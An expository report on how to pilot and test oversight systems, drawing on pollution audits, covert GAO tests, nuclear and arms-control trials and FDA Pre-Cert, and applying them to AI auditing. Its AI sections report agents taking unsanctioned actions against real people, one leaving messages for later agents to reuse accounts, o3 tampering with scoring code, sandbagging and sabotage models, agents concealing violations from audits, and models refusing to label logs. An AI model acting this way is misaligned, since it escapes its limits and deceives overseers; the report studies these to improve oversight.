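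Randomising AI companies is less promising because there are so few of them. Suppose two of four companies, picked at random, get a stricter audit, and both then do better than the other two. There are six ways to pick two companies from four, so chance alone would produce this result one time in six. Assigning auditors or individual files at random would make more sense, since a trial could include dozens of each.

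Unannounced tests show what checkers do on an ordinary day. The New York State Comptroller's calls to the city's complaint line were one such test. A trial can also combine announced and unannounced tests to measure how much the announcement affects the results. Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988) did this in a pilot for a planned accreditation scheme, reported in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*. They sent 50 volunteer laboratories both announced and unannounced samples, some containing common drugs and others containing none.

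In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an invented crisis. For example, an auditor reports on a Friday afternoon that a model due for release on Monday has helped a tester plan an attack, and the company's lawyers dispute the finding. The participants have to say who would decide what to do, under what legal authority and by when. The exercise takes an afternoon and can expose a gap in legal authority or a missing phone number. It can't show whether auditors would have found the problem, because the organisers have told them about it.

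### How many faults to plant

Let *m* be the checker's miss rate and *n* the number of planted faults. The chance of finding any one fault is 1 − *m*, so the chance of finding all of them is (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance that the trial exposes at least one miss is therefore 1 − (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| True miss rate | Chance that ten planted faults expose a miss | Planted faults needed for a 95% chance |
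|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 89% | 14 |
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |

Medical researchers use the same formula to plan pilots. *A simple formula for the calculation of sample size in pilot studies* (2015) gives a sample size of 59 for a problem that affects 5% of participants. A pilot can reveal more common problems with far fewer cases. If 30% of companies would misread a reporting form, trying it on five of them has an 83% chance of revealing the problem.

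The formula also limits what a perfect score can show. If a checker finds all *n* planted faults, its miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. It is a good approximation when *n* is above 30. At Houston, a single figure for the whole laboratory would hide the difference between sections. Toxicology had completed 381 cases without a failure, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 0.8%. Firearms had completed only 25, which leaves a limit of 11%.

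The organisers must also choose a pass mark, and planting more faults can let them choose one that fails fewer good teams without passing more weak ones. Suppose they plant 29 faults and demand a perfect score. A weak team that misses 10% of faults has only a 5% chance of passing, but a good team that misses 2% will fail 44% of the time. If they plant 46 faults and allow one miss, the weak team's chance stays at about 5% and the good team fails only 23% of the time.

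### When most alarms are false

If 100 of 10,000 AI safety reports contain a serious fault, auditors who detect 98% of the faulty reports and wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones will flag 98 faulty reports and 495 sound ones. Only about one in six of their 593 alarms will be real.

Better detection would hardly help. If the auditors found every fault, the proportion of alarms that were real would still be about one in six, whereas cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would raise it to a half. *The First Positive* gives a more extreme example, a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If a test for it never gives a false alarm, every positive result is real, but with just one false alarm per 13,000 healthy people, fewer than 5% are.

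A practical remedy is to have a second group of auditors check each alarm. If they had the same error rates as the first group and made independent mistakes, about 80% of the alarms they confirmed would be real. The true figure could be lower because the two groups may make some of the same mistakes, as Ulery and colleagues found when fingerprint examiners' misses overlapped.

Overestimating the rate of false alarms out of caution can cause errors. Suppose auditors raise no alarms on 60 sound reports. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 5% for the false-alarm rate. A regulator who treated this limit as the actual rate would assume that five alarms in six were false, but if the rate were really 0.5%, two thirds of the alarms would be real. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits can mislead in this way when used in further calculations, and recommends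 using everything already known about the likely rate. That is good advice for an established medical test, but harder to follow for AI auditors, who have almost no track record.

### When test runs are not independent

The detection formula applies to rare events as well as to missed faults. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%) of a cybersecurity test, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). A rehearsal of five runs would have had a 35% chance of including at least one such event, since 1 − (112/122)<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.35, and AISI would have needed about 35 runs for a 95% chance. Someone would also have had to notice the event. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and its staff found out because general security monitoring flagged unusual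 internet traffic.

These figures assume the runs were independent and equally risky, which they weren't. Anthropic's Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and accounted for all but one of the ten cases found in the 122 runs. At that rate, five runs of Mythos 5 would have revealed the behaviour 69% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one of 35 runs, so five runs of that model would have revealed it only 13% of the time. Some runs also had faulty instructions, which led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its limits.

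The runs could also affect one another. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. If AISI had rehearsed with one agent at a time and deleted its accounts after each run, it would not have discovered this, however many runs it did.

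## How well do auditors perform when someone checks their answers?

Researchers seldom check an auditor's answers against the truth, because somebody has to establish the truth first. One of the most thorough attempts took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where private auditors measure factory pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed the auditors' terms at about half of 473 plants and had other people repeat the measurements (*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, 2013).

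### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A court set up Gujarat's audit scheme in 1996. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, for about a day each time, and reported to the plant and to the state's pollution control board. On paper the scheme was strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports.

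But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Before the trial, auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $210 at the time), and plants that disclosed what they paid reported an average of about $510. A thorough audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, would have cost about $850, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back on audit work or given it up because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

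A regulator of AI auditors could watch for the same warning sign, an unusually low price. If Brundage and colleagues are roughly right that even a basic audit of a frontier developer costs $300,000, the regulator should look into one that costs $50,000.

In 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of 233 randomly chosen plants and paid the auditors from a central fund. Technical staff, mostly from engineering colleges and similar institutions, repeated the measurements for a random 20% of the auditors' visits, typically within a week. The auditors knew about these re-checks. In the first year, all auditors received a flat fee of about $960. In the second, the most accurate third earned about $1,120, the middle third $850 and the least accurate third $740.

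Under the old terms, auditors placed 73% of their readings for airborne particles in a narrow band just below the legal limit. When other people measured the same plants, 19% of the readings fell in that band. Under the new terms, auditors placed 39% of their readings there, compared with 14% in the re-checks. Pollution may have changed in the few days that usually passed between an audit and its re-check, but that would cause errors in both directions and wouldn't concentrate readings just below the limit.

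Under the new terms, auditors became 80% less likely to submit a false reading, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, though some clearly still did. The plants then cut their emissions by 28%, with most of the fall coming from the worst polluters.

The new terms had no clear effect on whether plants filed an audit at all. Between 26% and 36% of plants filed nothing, depending on the year and the group, and the authorities often didn't punish them for it. Better incentives for auditors can't fix New York's problem of employers who never post an audit.

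### Which of the changes worked?

Duflo and colleagues changed at least four things in the first year: who chose the auditor, who paid, whether anyone re-checked the readings, and how much the auditor earned. The flat fee was nearly double what plants on the old terms said they paid, and more auditors applied than the trial needed. Decent pay alone might have produced much of the improvement by letting auditors afford to take the samples, or the re-checks might have produced most of it. Pay for accuracy began only in the second year, but comparing the two years wouldn't isolate its effect, because by then the auditors had seen that the re-checks were real.

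Testing every combination of the four changes would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each, and an effect would have been much harder to detect in groups that small. There are probably fewer than 16 frontier AI companies, so nobody will run that experiment on AI audits. A government that wants Gujarat's result has good reason to copy all four changes. The six US companies that agreed in December 2026 to hire external auditors are closer to the plants on the old terms, which hired their own auditors.

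Gujarat may have kept only some of the reforms. Since 2015, the pollution board's software has assigned auditors at random across the state, and plants have paid a fixed price for audits. But J-PAL's description of the statewide scheme doesn't mention re-checks or pay for accuracy.

The same researchers also tested more frequent government inspections. Recently retired officials roughly doubled inspections, from two to four per plant per year. They cited more violations and threatened more plants with closure, but in a preliminary analysis pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no change. Duflo and colleagues think the plants didn't respond because any actual penalty was still several steps away. That explanation is plausible, and it suggests that quarterly audits of AI companies may accomplish little if no one has decided what happens after a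 bad result.

AI auditors probably face the same conflict of interest, but the remedies are harder to apply to them. Random assignment requires a pool of competent auditors, and few people can do this work. Paying auditors for accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with theirs. Two teams that sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two AI auditors may honestly disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. The organisers of an AI scheme could instead base the bonus on whether auditors find deliberately planted faults.

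Re-checks also depend on evidence that lasts. A second team can go back to a chimney the following week, but the record of what an AI agent did may be gone by then. *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden in which an agent can take an unauthorised action and try to conceal it. It reports their finding that more frequent audits deter some violations but encourage agents to conceal the rest more thoroughly. This theoretical result depends on the model's assumptions, but it suggests securing the logs before deciding how many to check.

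### Undercover buyers of radioactive material

Investigators who apply for a licence in the name of a fictitious company know in advance that the application should be refused. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly used such companies to test controls on radioactive materials. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses buyers of these materials in some states, and other states issue their own licences.

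GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007) describes a test that a congressional subcommittee requested to find out whether the NRC had done enough about earlier recommendations. The NRC had not done enough. It gave a genuine licence to a company that existed only on paper, and two suppliers then agreed to ship machines containing radioactive sources. GAO found that the machines together held enough material to reach category 3 on an international scale, which covers sources that are dangerous if not properly managed or protected.

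By the next round, regulators were visiting applicants' premises before issuing a licence. GAO reported in 2016 that it had set up three fictitious companies and that the controls stopped two of them. The third obtained a licence and enough purchase commitments for a category 2 quantity of radioactive material, which is more dangerous than category 3. NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* explains that the state concerned later reviewed the case and blamed an official who hadn't followed all of its licensing procedures. The visits were an improvement, but they still depended on one official following every procedure.

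In the 2022 round, investigators went further and used shell companies to order and pay for radioactive material from two US vendors. Federal Times' *Shell companies purchase radioactive materials, prompting push for nuclear licensing reform* reports that the vendors delivered it. The shipments were category 3 amounts, according to Physics Today. GAO had already pointed out in 2016 that the rules on sellers' checks were too weak, and it now recommended that the NRC tighten them immediately. The NRC sent reminders to licence holders and said that a planned change to its regulations would address the investigators' methods. The covert test found a problem the regulator had known about for six years, so the failure was in the power to act on findings rather than in detection.

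These rounds don't show a trend, because the earlier two concentrated on getting a licence and the 2022 test on making a purchase. They are also weak evidence of how often the controls fail, since one failure in three attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Investigators need to get through only once to prove that the controls can be beaten, but a covert test can't detect excessive caution unless they also send in some genuine applicants.

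GAO has since applied the method to AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that investigators working covertly used common AI platforms to create viable attack plans.

Covert tests would suit parts of an AI oversight regime well. A tester could pose as a start-up, ask ten audit firms for a clean report on a product with an obvious defect, and see which supplied one. A regulator's own inspectorate could send the regulator a fake tip, supposedly from a company insider, and time the response. But nobody could pass off a shell company as a frontier developer, because there are so few frontier developers and the auditors know them all.

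### Blind games with altered models

AI researchers can also build the models that auditors examine. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. Three of the four found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). The result was encouraging about how often auditors miss a problem, but it provided little evidence about how often they raise false alarms, because the organisers hadn't built sound models designed to mislead the teams into a wrong accusation.

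*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect models that "sandbag", or hide their abilities during a test. One team at AISI prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that did not. A second team of three or four people had to say which were which, and a referee enforced the rules. To win outright, the auditors had to give each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, give no other model more than 50%, and back each accusation with evidence that was reasonably easy to follow.

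After an easier practice game, the auditors had 160 person-hours to examine the five models but could not train them. They classified only one correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and accusing all three sound models. The organisers then gave them another 80 person-hours and let them train the models on a few correct answers, without telling them their earlier result. The auditors found the sandbagger they had missed but still accused all three sound models, so they scored two out of five, the same as someone who accused every model without examining any.

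This comparison comes about as close as any in the blind games to isolating the effect of access, because the same people examined the same models with more freedom, though they also had more time, which may have helped. Training on a single correct answer restored the full abilities of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the models that weren't sandbagging too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less to a regulator who only wants to know how dangerous a model might be, because the training reveals the ability either way.

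Few outside auditors could use the technique now. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports that the more promising methods need deeper access than companies often grant, while methods that rely only on a model's answers were largely ineffective. Auditors who are given only a chat window in a pilot will therefore probably do poorly at detecting sandbagging, however good they are.

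The AISI game was deliberately harsh, because the team preparing the models could train them directly to underperform. That is closer to developer dishonesty than to an accident. A model that sandbagged without such training might be easier to catch, because it would have to reason about when to do so, or harder, if it adapted to the auditors' methods. Taylor and colleagues also warn that one team of auditors and ten models, including those in the practice game, are too few to yield a reliable detection rate.

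### What a friendlier game found

Auditors did much better in Anthropic's next game. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two that had no such training. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a human researcher then had two hours to reach a verdict. He classified all five models correctly, which someone tossing a coin for each model would do once in 32 attempts.

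The automated auditor would have failed without the researcher, because its overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded strong evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended to cause harm, but lost this when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed other, minor misbehaviour. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations that scored highest for worrying behaviour. It would be an avoidable mistake for an audit regime to accept an automated summary without having a person read the worst cases.

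Success in two hours here and failure after 160 person-hours at AISI don't show that Anthropic has better auditors. The Anthropic saboteurs had no training in concealing what they did, as the title of the work indicates. The human auditor was also a co-author and performs a similar role in Anthropic's real audits. That makes the test a realistic check on the company's own procedure, but weak evidence of how an outsider with less experience of these models would do. Treutlein and colleagues note that the game also didn't test for evaluation awareness.

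AuditBench itself is the best source for results based on more than five models. It is a collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a particular country. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. When it could only chat with the model, it identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used another AI model to produce a wide variety of prompts, raised this to 58%.

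Even the 58% figure somewhat overstates how well the investigator did. It could make ten guesses about each model, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted the attempt as a success if any of them was right. In a real audit, any wrong guesses would be false alarms. All 56 models also had something wrong with them, so the test couldn't show how often the investigator would accuse a sound one. On the other hand, the investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is now more than a year old, and today's best models would probably do better.

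The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models trained in one way, but the tool helped little on the hardest models trained in another. The organisers of an audit trial could therefore make their auditors look excellent or hopeless at finding the same faults by changing how they planted them. Planting each fault in several ways would at least show how much the results vary.

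In AuditBench, tools that examine a model's internal activity did worse overall than the best tools that rely on its answers. This seems to contradict AISI's experience, probably because the tasks differed. Many of AuditBench's models revealed their faults if asked the right question, whereas AISI's auditors had to distinguish a weak model from a capable one imitating it. Inside access was still decisive for some faults. One AuditBench model subtly argued against AI regulation. The investigator never identified this by chatting with the model, but succeeded 88% of the time with a tool that described the model's internal activity in words. Sheshadri and colleagues give this as an especially large gain.

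Tools that worked well in isolation often failed to help the investigator. It stopped using a good tool after a few tries, followed misleading results, or drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. Giving auditors many tools doesn't necessarily improve their chance of finding anything, so an audit trial should score the auditors' conclusions rather than the tools they had.

### AI models as readers of agents' logs

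As companies run more agents, auditors will more often face logs that no human team could read. When METR investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, it had to delegate much of the reading to AI, and it warned that the AI was often unreliable. In October, the researchers Andy Hall and Dan Thompson measured how unreliable such AI readers are.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, asked five AI models to find sandbagging and reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score instead of doing the task. The models read logs that METR (2025) had collected from agents working on test tasks. Human reviewers had labelled the logs for misbehaviour, and the collection included a large set of confirmed sound runs for comparison. When the best AI auditors wrongly flagged 5% of sound logs, they caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

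The reward hacking figure is more trustworthy than the sandbagging figure because METR's collection includes agents that cheated without being asked to. One of them, OpenAI's o3, tampered with the code that scored its work. Every AI auditor caught that case, though they missed some less obvious ones. In most of the sandbagging cases, researchers had told a model to do badly. A model that sandbagged without being told to might leave quite different traces, and AuditBench shows roughly how much a detection rate can change when the faults come from a different source. It would be unwise to assume that auditors will catch 80% of real sandbagging.

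The correct answers are also less certain here than in GAO's tests, where the investigators knew that the companies were fake. If an AI auditor noticed cheating that a human reviewer had overlooked, this would count as a false alarm. The scoring can't show whether AI auditors are better than people, because people decided which answers were correct.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are unsuitable for jobs in which an auditor must catch nearly every case, because lowering the miss rate causes too many false alarms. They think the models are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The arithmetic partly supports them. Suppose an AI auditor catches 80% of bad logs, wrongly flags 5% of sound ones and flags 8% of all the logs it reads. About 4% of the logs must be bad, since 0.8 × 4% + 0.05 × 96% = 8%. The estimate of 4% is correct even though three in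 five of the flagged logs are sound.

The estimate is sensitive to the auditor's false alarm rate, though. If that rate is 7% instead of 5% on a new company's logs, and the auditor still flags 8% of them, only about 1.4% of the logs are bad. Anyone using AI auditors this way should first measure their false alarm rate on a sample of sound logs from that company, which requires people to read the sample carefully.

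Two of the newest models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5, produced no results because they refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's original wording so they could compare results. An auditor who hadn't rehearsed could run into the same refusal halfway through a real investigation.

Hall and Thompson are starting to study whether a model goes easy on other models from the same company. If it does, Gujarat's problem could recur even when a company hires an independent auditor. The auditor might have the company's own model read the logs, perhaps because it is already installed on the company's secure computers. Until someone has measured the bias, the auditor should choose which model reads the logs, and a model from a different developer should read a sample of them.

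## What did nuclear, chemical-weapons and medical regulators learn from trying systems out first?

Gujarat's trial changed the terms for one group of auditors. In 1999 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, ran a larger trial, testing a complete new system for inspecting and rating nuclear power plants at 13 sites before switching over the rest. Seismologists, chemical-weapons inspectors, nuclear weapons scientists and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have also tested oversight systems, with mixed results.

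### Thirteen nuclear plants

The NRC wanted its ratings to depend less on inspectors' opinions. Under the new system, the Reactor Oversight Process, each operator reports performance indicators, such as the number of certain emergency shutdowns, and inspectors check areas the indicators don't cover. Each indicator and inspection finding gets a colour, starting with green for very low risk and white for low to moderate risk. A table called the action matrix then sets out how the NRC should respond.

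The pilot ran from 30 May to 27 November 1999. According to the NRC's *Pilot Program*, the plants varied in design and performance. The operators volunteered their indicator data and could perhaps have withheld it. But the inspections were real and the operators couldn't refuse them, and the NRC took enforcement action under its new policy.

NRC (1999) set out success criteria before the pilot began, many of them numerical. For example, at least eight of the nine sites had to be reporting each indicator accurately by the end. To find out whether its inspection procedures were clear, the NRC checked how much time inspectors spent on each one. At eight of the nine sites, this had to be within 25% of the average. The test is clever and easy to run, although one plant might take longer than another for reasons other than a confusing procedure.

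Gillespie's *Comments on Revised Reactor Oversight Process* attaches the final report of a panel that evaluated the results. Of the 20 criteria the report discusses, the new system met ten and missed four, which concerned the accuracy of the indicators, the clarity of the procedures, the time taken to rate findings and the publication of data. The panel had too little data to judge another four and didn't specifically evaluate the last two.

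The panel still advised the NRC to go ahead. Reporting errors had declined during the pilot, and only a few of them would have changed the NRC's response to a plant, which is a good reason to tolerate them. The panel was less persuasive about the unclear procedures, which it simply said should not delay the launch.

It would have been hard for this pilot to fail. A missed criterion meant there was a problem to fix before launch, and the NRC would judge overall success by weighing everything together, including the first year of full use. Six of the panel's 13 members worked for the NRC and five for the nuclear industry. The chairman was deputy director of the NRC division that managed inspections. But the other two members were from the state of Illinois and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a public interest group, and the panel reached its overall recommendation by consensus.

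The pilot did lead to many fixes. Travers (2000), in *Results of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process Pilot Program*, reports that the NRC dropped the indicator for leakage from the containment, the structure that keeps radioactive material inside a plant. Some operators had recorded leakage before repairs and others after, so the figures weren't comparable. The NRC also gave operators 21 days instead of 14 to report their data, and gave its regional staff eight weeks instead of four to finish their periodic assessments. The four-week timetable was impractical, even though the panel counted that criterion as met.

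The pilot also exposed a potentially dangerous error in the NRC's worksheets for rating findings. Staff compared them with the operators' own risk studies and found that they sometimes underestimated the risk because they left out certain ways a reactor core could be damaged. The NRC planned to visit every plant to correct the worksheets, but didn't expect to finish until about a month after the launch.

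The pilot provided little evidence about how the system would handle a plant in serious trouble. Inspectors made only three white findings, and the NRC used only the first two columns of the action matrix. Staff tested the more serious responses on paper, using past events at other plants. Some regional staff doubted that the new system would spot a declining plant before its safety margins had shrunk significantly. Travers expected experience to ease this concern, but the pilot gave no strong reason to dismiss it.

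People also disagreed about general weaknesses, such as a plant's failure to correct its own mistakes. Some wanted the NRC to be able to act on these directly, while others thought they would show up in the indicators or findings soon enough. As a compromise, the NRC let inspectors describe such weaknesses but ruled out extra action until an indicator or finding was at least white. The pilot couldn't show who was right, because it lasted only six months and included no seriously declining plant.

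In March 2000 the NRC's commissioners approved the launch for every operating plant except D.C. Cook, which was already under special oversight. *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2000) records their warning that full-scale use "will inevitably reveal issues that were not exposed in the pilot program". The NRC in effect treated the first year as another stage of the trial, with a second panel to evaluate it. *Summary of the Initial Implementation Evaluation Panel Meeting of April 25, 2001* (Plisco, 2001) describes that panel as an independent monitor.

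### A rehearsal for the test ban

A ban on nuclear tests needs a way to detect underground explosions, and a worldwide network of seismometers can pick up the shaking they cause. A group of scientific experts in Geneva began working on such a network in 1976 and ran three large technical tests of it. GSETT-1 took place in 1984, GSETT-2 in 1991, and GSETT-3 began in 1995, while governments were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) traces the treaty's verification system back to this group.

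GSETT-2 was the first of the three tests to put heavy demands on the exchange of full recordings as well as summary measurements. The Conference on Disarmament (1991) gives the preliminary results. For 42 days, 34 countries sent data from 60 stations to four experimental data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. The centres had to match signals from the same event, locate the event and publish a final bulletin within seven days.

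The communications worked well. Fewer than 2% of some 36,000 messages had formatting errors, although the centres received more than 3,000 duplicates. Lateness was a bigger problem. About 20% of the 65,000 reported signals missed the deadline. The final bulletins were generally a day or two late, and a few were at least 15 days late.

The centres left more than half of the signals unmatched to any event. Many of these signals came from real tremors. About half the stations were in or near Europe, where they picked up many quarry blasts and other small local tremors that no distant station could confirm. Daily data volumes had doubled since the earlier stages of GSETT-2, partly because countries were reporting more of these tremors. A scheme for reporting AI incidents could have the same problem if the most conscientious companies reported large numbers of trivial incidents.

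The group didn't publish a rate of false events with these results, but it had two signs that the bulletins were unreliable. The four centres were supposed to reach essentially the same results, yet only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins were reported by all four. The larger earthquakes were also scattered around the boundaries between the earth's plates instead of lying along them. Geologists already knew where those boundaries were, so this was a useful independent check.

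The group had not yet addressed how to tell an explosion from an earthquake, which is what governments most want to know from such a network. But it discovered the conflicting results from its data centres while the design was still easy to change, and GSETT-3 used a single international data centre instead of four.

### Inspecting a site without learning its secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows any member country to request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another. During the negotiations, governments worried that inspectors would learn military secrets, and chemical companies worried about trade secrets. Several governments therefore held trial inspections on their own territory. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) explains that the trials prepared countries for their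 future duties and also showed how the draft treaty could be improved.

Trials continued after the negotiations. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) lists eight countries that had practised challenge inspections, which can last up to 84 hours. The British trials concentrated on protecting secrets, and British officials concluded from them that a host can allow some form of access to even the most sensitive building if it prepares the site carefully. They also found that inspectors became suspicious when a host was too helpful, because the inspectors felt they were being led.

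All these trials used teams of about ten inspectors, although a large military or industrial site might need many more. To explore the difference, 28 experts met in Washington in 2002 and discussed an invented case that called for 30 inspectors. The organisers specified that the only two airlines flying to the country had room for just ten inspectors per flight, a problem that would not have come up in planning for a small team.

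By then the treaty had been in force for five years and no country had requested a real challenge inspection. The United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations without requesting one. Trial inspections can show whether inspectors would cope on site, but not whether any government would be willing to request an inspection.

Routine inspections turned up problems that years of trials hadn't settled. In *Verification under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Manley (2002) calls the system a resounding success after more than 1,200 inspections, but says it still had problems with companies' declarations, the list of approved equipment and sampling.

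Nuclear warheads are even harder to inspect, because they are secret. In 2007 the United Kingdom and Norway began studying how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that another country had dismantled one. They swapped roles for the first two exercises, in December 2008 and June 2009. Norway played "Torland", which had nuclear weapons, and the British played inspectors from "Luvania", which had none. A radioactive cobalt-60 source stood in for the bomb's core.

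*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes the main tool, called an information barrier. A detector measures the energies of gamma rays from a sealed container, and software compares them with those expected from the declared material. The device then shows a green light if enough of the material is present or a red one if not, and deletes its measurements. The two countries designed it together so that both could trust its result.

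The inspectors also had to make sure that nobody removed the core during the dismantling. They checked the room for radiation before work began and put seals on it. After each stage, they used the information barrier on the container that was supposed to hold the core and ordinary radiation detectors on all the others. To stop the host from swapping the seals, they added glitter set in glue and photographed the random pattern.

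In the 2009 exercise, some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly. The host had too few escorts, so inspectors could sometimes take measurements unsupervised. Norway and the United Kingdom admit to "obvious weaknesses" in both the verification and the host's security, yet both teams finished highly confident that they had done their jobs.

The exercises also left a fundamental gap, which Norway and the United Kingdom call the "initialization problem". The inspectors could follow an object through the process, but they couldn't confirm that it had been a nuclear weapon in the first place. The barrier also gave a green light all four times the inspectors used it in 2009, which is little evidence of whether it would have caught a fake.

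Because security at the Norwegian site had been light, the two countries held a tougher exercise at a British nuclear weapons site in December 2010, this time with Norwegians as the inspectors. The planners told the British hosts to put security first and to be reactive rather than helpful. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012) reports that the three-day exercise included one day of negotiation and one day on site.

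The hosts limited each visit to the "facility" to 75 minutes. The inspectors took "facility" to mean the room with the container, but the hosts meant the whole building, so the inspectors lost much of their time changing into protective clothing. Both sides also lost sight of the seals at times before anyone applied them. The inspectors achieved their formal objectives but had little confidence in the results.

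The UK-Norway Initiative concludes that a cooperative host could make inspections easier and increase confidence in them. That is probably right, but the 2010 exercise also differed in its site, inspectors and task. More importantly, an inspector's confidence doesn't measure accuracy, since a friendly host who was cheating might inspire more confidence than an honest one who was difficult. The two countries recognised in 2010 that they needed a way to measure confidence. At a workshop the following year, they agreed with the United States and 12 countries without nuclear weapons that the methods still needed major development, according to the Initiative's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015).

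An AI auditor could use something like an information barrier to check a claim about a company's secret training data or unreleased model. The auditor and the company would write a test program together, run it on the company's computers and release only a yes or no. But the auditor would have an initialization problem too, because the program might give an accurate answer about a model that isn't the one the company uses.

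### The software pilot that ended in a refusal

The FDA normally reviews medical devices one at a time, which is awkward for software that makers keep updating. In July 2017 it began piloting precertification, or Pre-Cert, in which it would first appraise how well a company develops and monitors its software. A company that did well could then get a shorter review of each product.

Nine volunteer companies took part. FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) attributes the number to a law on government paperwork, which requires special approval before an agency asks ten or more people or companies the same questions. The FDA also couldn't demand information beyond what existing law required. The companies provided a lot voluntarily, but in forms that were hard to compare.

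The FDA first tried the new method on products it had already reviewed. It found that a summary of a company's appraisal should be either a short statement that the company had passed or a detailed report. Anything in between raised more questions than it answered, especially for reviewers who hadn't seen the appraisals. The FDA then tested the method alongside its normal review of new products. The normal review always decided the outcome, so a mistake in the pilot couldn't put an unsafe product on the market.

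This second test had too few products to be very informative. The FDA could use only its procedure for new types of device, and any special rules it set for a pilot product would also have applied to similar products from companies other than the nine volunteers.

The FDA didn't set criteria before the early appraisals because it didn't want to restrict the design too soon. As a result, the findings weren't specific enough to support regulatory decisions. The FDA collected 250 possible indicators and metrics on complaints, defects, security and other topics, but these didn't amount to a standard for passing.

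In September 2022 the FDA concluded that Pre-Cert was "not practical" under its existing legal powers and that a new approach would need a change in the law. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* mentions an expert who had warned the agency early on that it lacked the authority. A few weeks of legal work before the launch might have saved much of the five years spent on the pilot.

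New powers wouldn't have solved everything, because the FDA also found that appraising a company couldn't replace checks on the clinical performance and cybersecurity of all its moderate-risk products. The agency couldn't yet identify even the low-risk products for which an appraisal would be enough. This result matters for proposals to audit AI companies instead of testing their models, because a careful company can still make a dangerous product.

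### Which trials could have said no?

| Trial | Who took part | Pass criteria set in advance? | Could it have ended in refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC pilot, 1999 | 13 plants, with real inspections and volunteered data | Yes, many of them numerical | Yes, but a missed criterion normally led to a repair |
| GSETT-2, 1991 | 34 countries, all volunteers | Deadlines and formats, but no overall pass mark | No, it was a technical experiment |
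| Chemical-weapons trial inspections | Governments that offered their own sites | No common pass mark | No, but they could change the draft treaty |
| UK–Norway exercises, 2008–2010 | Two governments, both volunteers | No pass mark for the inspection methods | No, the treaty was fictional |
| FDA Pre-Cert, 2017–2022 | Nine companies, all volunteers | Not for the early appraisals | Yes, and it did |

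The NRC had the clearest criteria but went ahead despite missing four of them. The FDA, which had some of the vaguest, was the only regulator to abandon its plan. It mainly cited a legal obstacle, which the nine companies could not have removed however well they performed. So publishing criteria isn't enough to make refusal a real possibility. The organisers also need to decide in advance which failures would stop the launch.

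A trial can still be worth holding even if it can't end in refusal. The planners of the 2010 UK–Norway exercise defined success as fully exploring how security affects inspections, and accepted beforehand that the inspectors might leave dissatisfied. The exercise could therefore succeed without anyone making the inspections look good. It is easier to define success this way when no launch date or product depends on the result.

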